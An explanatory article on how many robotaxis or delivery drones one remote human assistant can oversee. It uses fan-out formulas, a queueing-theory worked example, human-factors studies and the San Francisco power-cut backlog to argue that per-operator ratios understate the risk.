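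An adviser can be much slower because the car still brakes for pedestrians while it waits, so a 20-second wait for an answer usually only delays the passenger. Waymo's advisers also don't have to watch for rare events, because they respond when a car requests help and do not passively monitor its video. This avoids the vigilance decrement, but it depends on the car detecting that it needs help. The car will not send a request if its software misinterprets a scene with high confidence.

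Waymo says its staff "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle" (The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026)). A team in the United States that handles crashes and other incidents can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph. But Tesla told Senator Edward Markey that its staff occasionally drive cars remotely at up to 10 mph, as a last resort, to move them out of a bad position (techyes' *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla* (2026)). Delays in remote driving matter less at low speed, because a car at 10 mph travels only about 2 metres in half a second.

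Wrong advice can still be dangerous if the car follows it. All seven companies that Markey questioned said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) replied that an NTSB investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this claim. The car's ability to reject bad advice is also limited, because it would seldom need to ask if it could reliably judge the answer.

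### How many cars per person

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026). The fleet covers over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. If the cars average 15 mph in city traffic, about 1,600 are moving at a typical moment, or 23 per agent. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars but have since relaxed this, according to Human Progress (2026).

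These ratios do not show how busy the agents are. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies told Markey how often its staff intervene. An agent with 43 cars would have almost nothing to do if each car needed help once a day, but could not keep up if each needed it every ten minutes.

Researchers estimate the number of vehicles one person can handle from two times. Neglect time, *NT*, is how long a vehicle runs well before it needs attention. Interaction time, *IT*, is how long the person spends on it. While one vehicle runs alone for *NT*, the person can attend to *NT*/*IT* others. Adding the original vehicle gives the fan-out:

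$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich introduced this measure for robots in 2003. For a car that runs for an hour and then needs one minute of help, it gives 61 cars per person. But the person would have no free time, and the requests would have to arrive exactly one minute apart. In practice, two cars will sometimes need help at once, and one will have to wait.

Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added the waiting time, *WT*, in 2008:

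$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

*WT* includes time in the queue, time for the operator to switch to the new vehicle and understand its situation, and time lost before the operator notices that it needs help. Queueing theory can estimate the time in the queue.

### A worked example

Suppose one operator looks after 40 cars. Each car makes one request an hour, and a request takes one minute on average. Requests arrive at a rate λ of 40 an hour, and the operator can handle μ = 60 an hour. The mean wait before the operator starts on a request is

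$$W = \frac{\lambda}{\mu(\mu - \lambda)} = \frac{40}{60 \times 20} = \frac{1}{30} \text{ hour} = 2 \text{ minutes}$$

Now suppose five such operators share their 200 cars, and whoever is free takes the next request. A standard result, the Erlang C formula, gives a 33% chance that all five are busy when a request arrives. The mean wait is that probability divided by the operators' spare capacity, which is 300 − 200 = 100 requests an hour:

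$$W = \frac{0.327}{100} \text{ hour} \approx 12 \text{ seconds}$$

| | One operator, 40 cars | Five operators, 200 cars |
|---|---:|---:|
| Requests that have to wait | 67% | 33% |
| Mean wait | 2 min | 12 s |
| Wait longer than 10 seconds | 63% | 25% |
| Wait longer than 1 minute | 48% | 6% |
| Wait longer than 5 minutes | 13% | less than 0.01% |

Both arrangements have 40 cars per operator, and each operator is busy two-thirds of the time. Sharing shortens waits because a free operator can take a request that would otherwise queue for a busy one. A regulator that set only a maximum number of cars per operator would treat the two arrangements as equally safe. Even the shared team is too slow for emergencies, because a quarter of its requests wait more than 10 seconds before anyone looks at them.

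The wait also changes the fan-out, and since more cars mean longer waits, the two have to be calculated together. For a lone operator, the two calculations agree at about 30 cars, where the mean wait is one minute and the corrected formula gives 60/2 + 1 = 31. Allowing for queues roughly halves the original estimate of 61. The corrected formula penalises delay only roughly, by counting a vehicle's waiting time as if it used up the operator's time. A two-minute wait may be harmless for a taxi at the kerb but unacceptable for one on a tram line, so a designer should start from how long the vehicle can safely wait.

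The calculation assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, so the gaps between them follow an exponential distribution. It assumes that the time each request takes is also exponentially distributed, with many short requests and a few long ones. The assumption about request times matters less. If every request took exactly one minute, the mean wait for the lone operator would fall from two minutes to one.

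### What experiments add

Queueing formulas assume that the operator works at a constant speed. Cummings and Mitchell tested people supervising several simulated drones and found that including all the waiting times cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%. Most of the loss occurred because operators lost track of the situation, and queues accounted for less. Even when the drones were highly automated and people stepped in only for exceptions, capacity was 36% lower than predicted by the formula that left out waiting times.

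Each switch between vehicles repeats the out-of-the-loop problem. A remote worker who has just helped one car past roadworks has to look at a new street from a different car and work out why that car stopped. The interaction time in the formula should include the time this takes. If a company measures interaction time with staff who already know what the problem is, it will overestimate how many cars each person can handle.

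Performance also drops before people run out of time. In a 2007 study of people redirecting missiles in flight, Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain found that performance suffered once operators were busy more than about 70% of the time. The operator with 40 cars is busy 67% of the time, and two more cars would bring that to 70%. Missile control is a military task with its own pressures, so the threshold may be different for robotaxis, but staff who are busy all the time are still likely to perform worse.

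Automation can raise the number of vehicles one person can oversee. In a 2005 study by Stephen Dixon, Wickens and Dervon Chang, 36 licensed pilots each flew one or two simulated drones. Pilots did better when an autopilot flew the drones or when a sound alerted them to system faults, because their tasks interfered with each other less. Such experiments usually involve a few vehicles and an hour or two of work, so they are better evidence of what overloads people than of whether one person can oversee 40 cars through a night shift.

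### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco's electricity customers and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo said a few days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

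The power cut broke the assumption that requests are independent. Sharing staff normally works because different groups of cars need help at different times. With 70 operators sharing 2,800 cars, on the example's figures, only about 1 request in 1,100 would have to wait. Sharing loses this benefit when the same event affects the whole fleet.

Suppose each of the 200 cars in the example now needs help after every 10 minutes of driving. The five operators can still handle only five requests a minute, so each car gets help about once every 40 minutes. It drives for 10 of those minutes, gets help for 1 and waits for the other 29. At any moment, about 145 of the 200 cars are stopped in the street waiting, and they may block each other and cause new requests. The example is invented, but it shows how the average wait can rise from 12 seconds to about 29 minutes when requests become six times as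 frequent.

To keep operators no busier than before, the company would need 30 instead of 5, and it could not add them within minutes. Reducing the number of questions is more practical. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was new, and that it would give its cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. This removes a human check based on past experience, so it is safe only if the checks had rarely caught a mistake. A company could also let one answer apply to many cars, or have cars pull over before they join a queue.

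*San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that further traffic jams in the city on 4 July 2026, along with the power-cut failures, prompted public scrutiny of driverless cars. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed federal standards intended to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews. To show that it could meet such a standard, a company would have to test its remote staff in a simulated city-wide failure, because records from ordinary days would provide very little evidence of how they would perform in one.

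### Delivery drones

The same staffing question is more urgent for drones. The US rules for small commercial drones, Part 107, normally require a remote pilot to keep the drone in sight and to fly only one at a time. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine flights beyond the operator's sight by drones that would mostly fly themselves. An "operations supervisor" would be responsible for the whole operation, and "flight coordinators" would oversee the flights and intervene if necessary. Under the simpler of two kinds of approval, a delivery company could have up to 100 drones in use. Part 108 was still a proposal in early 2026, when the FAA reopened part of it for public comment.

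A hovering drone uses battery while it waits for an answer. If one coordinator had 40 drones and the same workload as in the example, 13% of requests would go unanswered for more than five minutes, which could be longer than a drone's reserve battery lasts. Each drone therefore needs something safe to do without an answer, such as flying home or landing at a site the company has prepared. Those sites need enough room for the whole fleet, because a thunderstorm or a lost network connection can send every drone to them at once.
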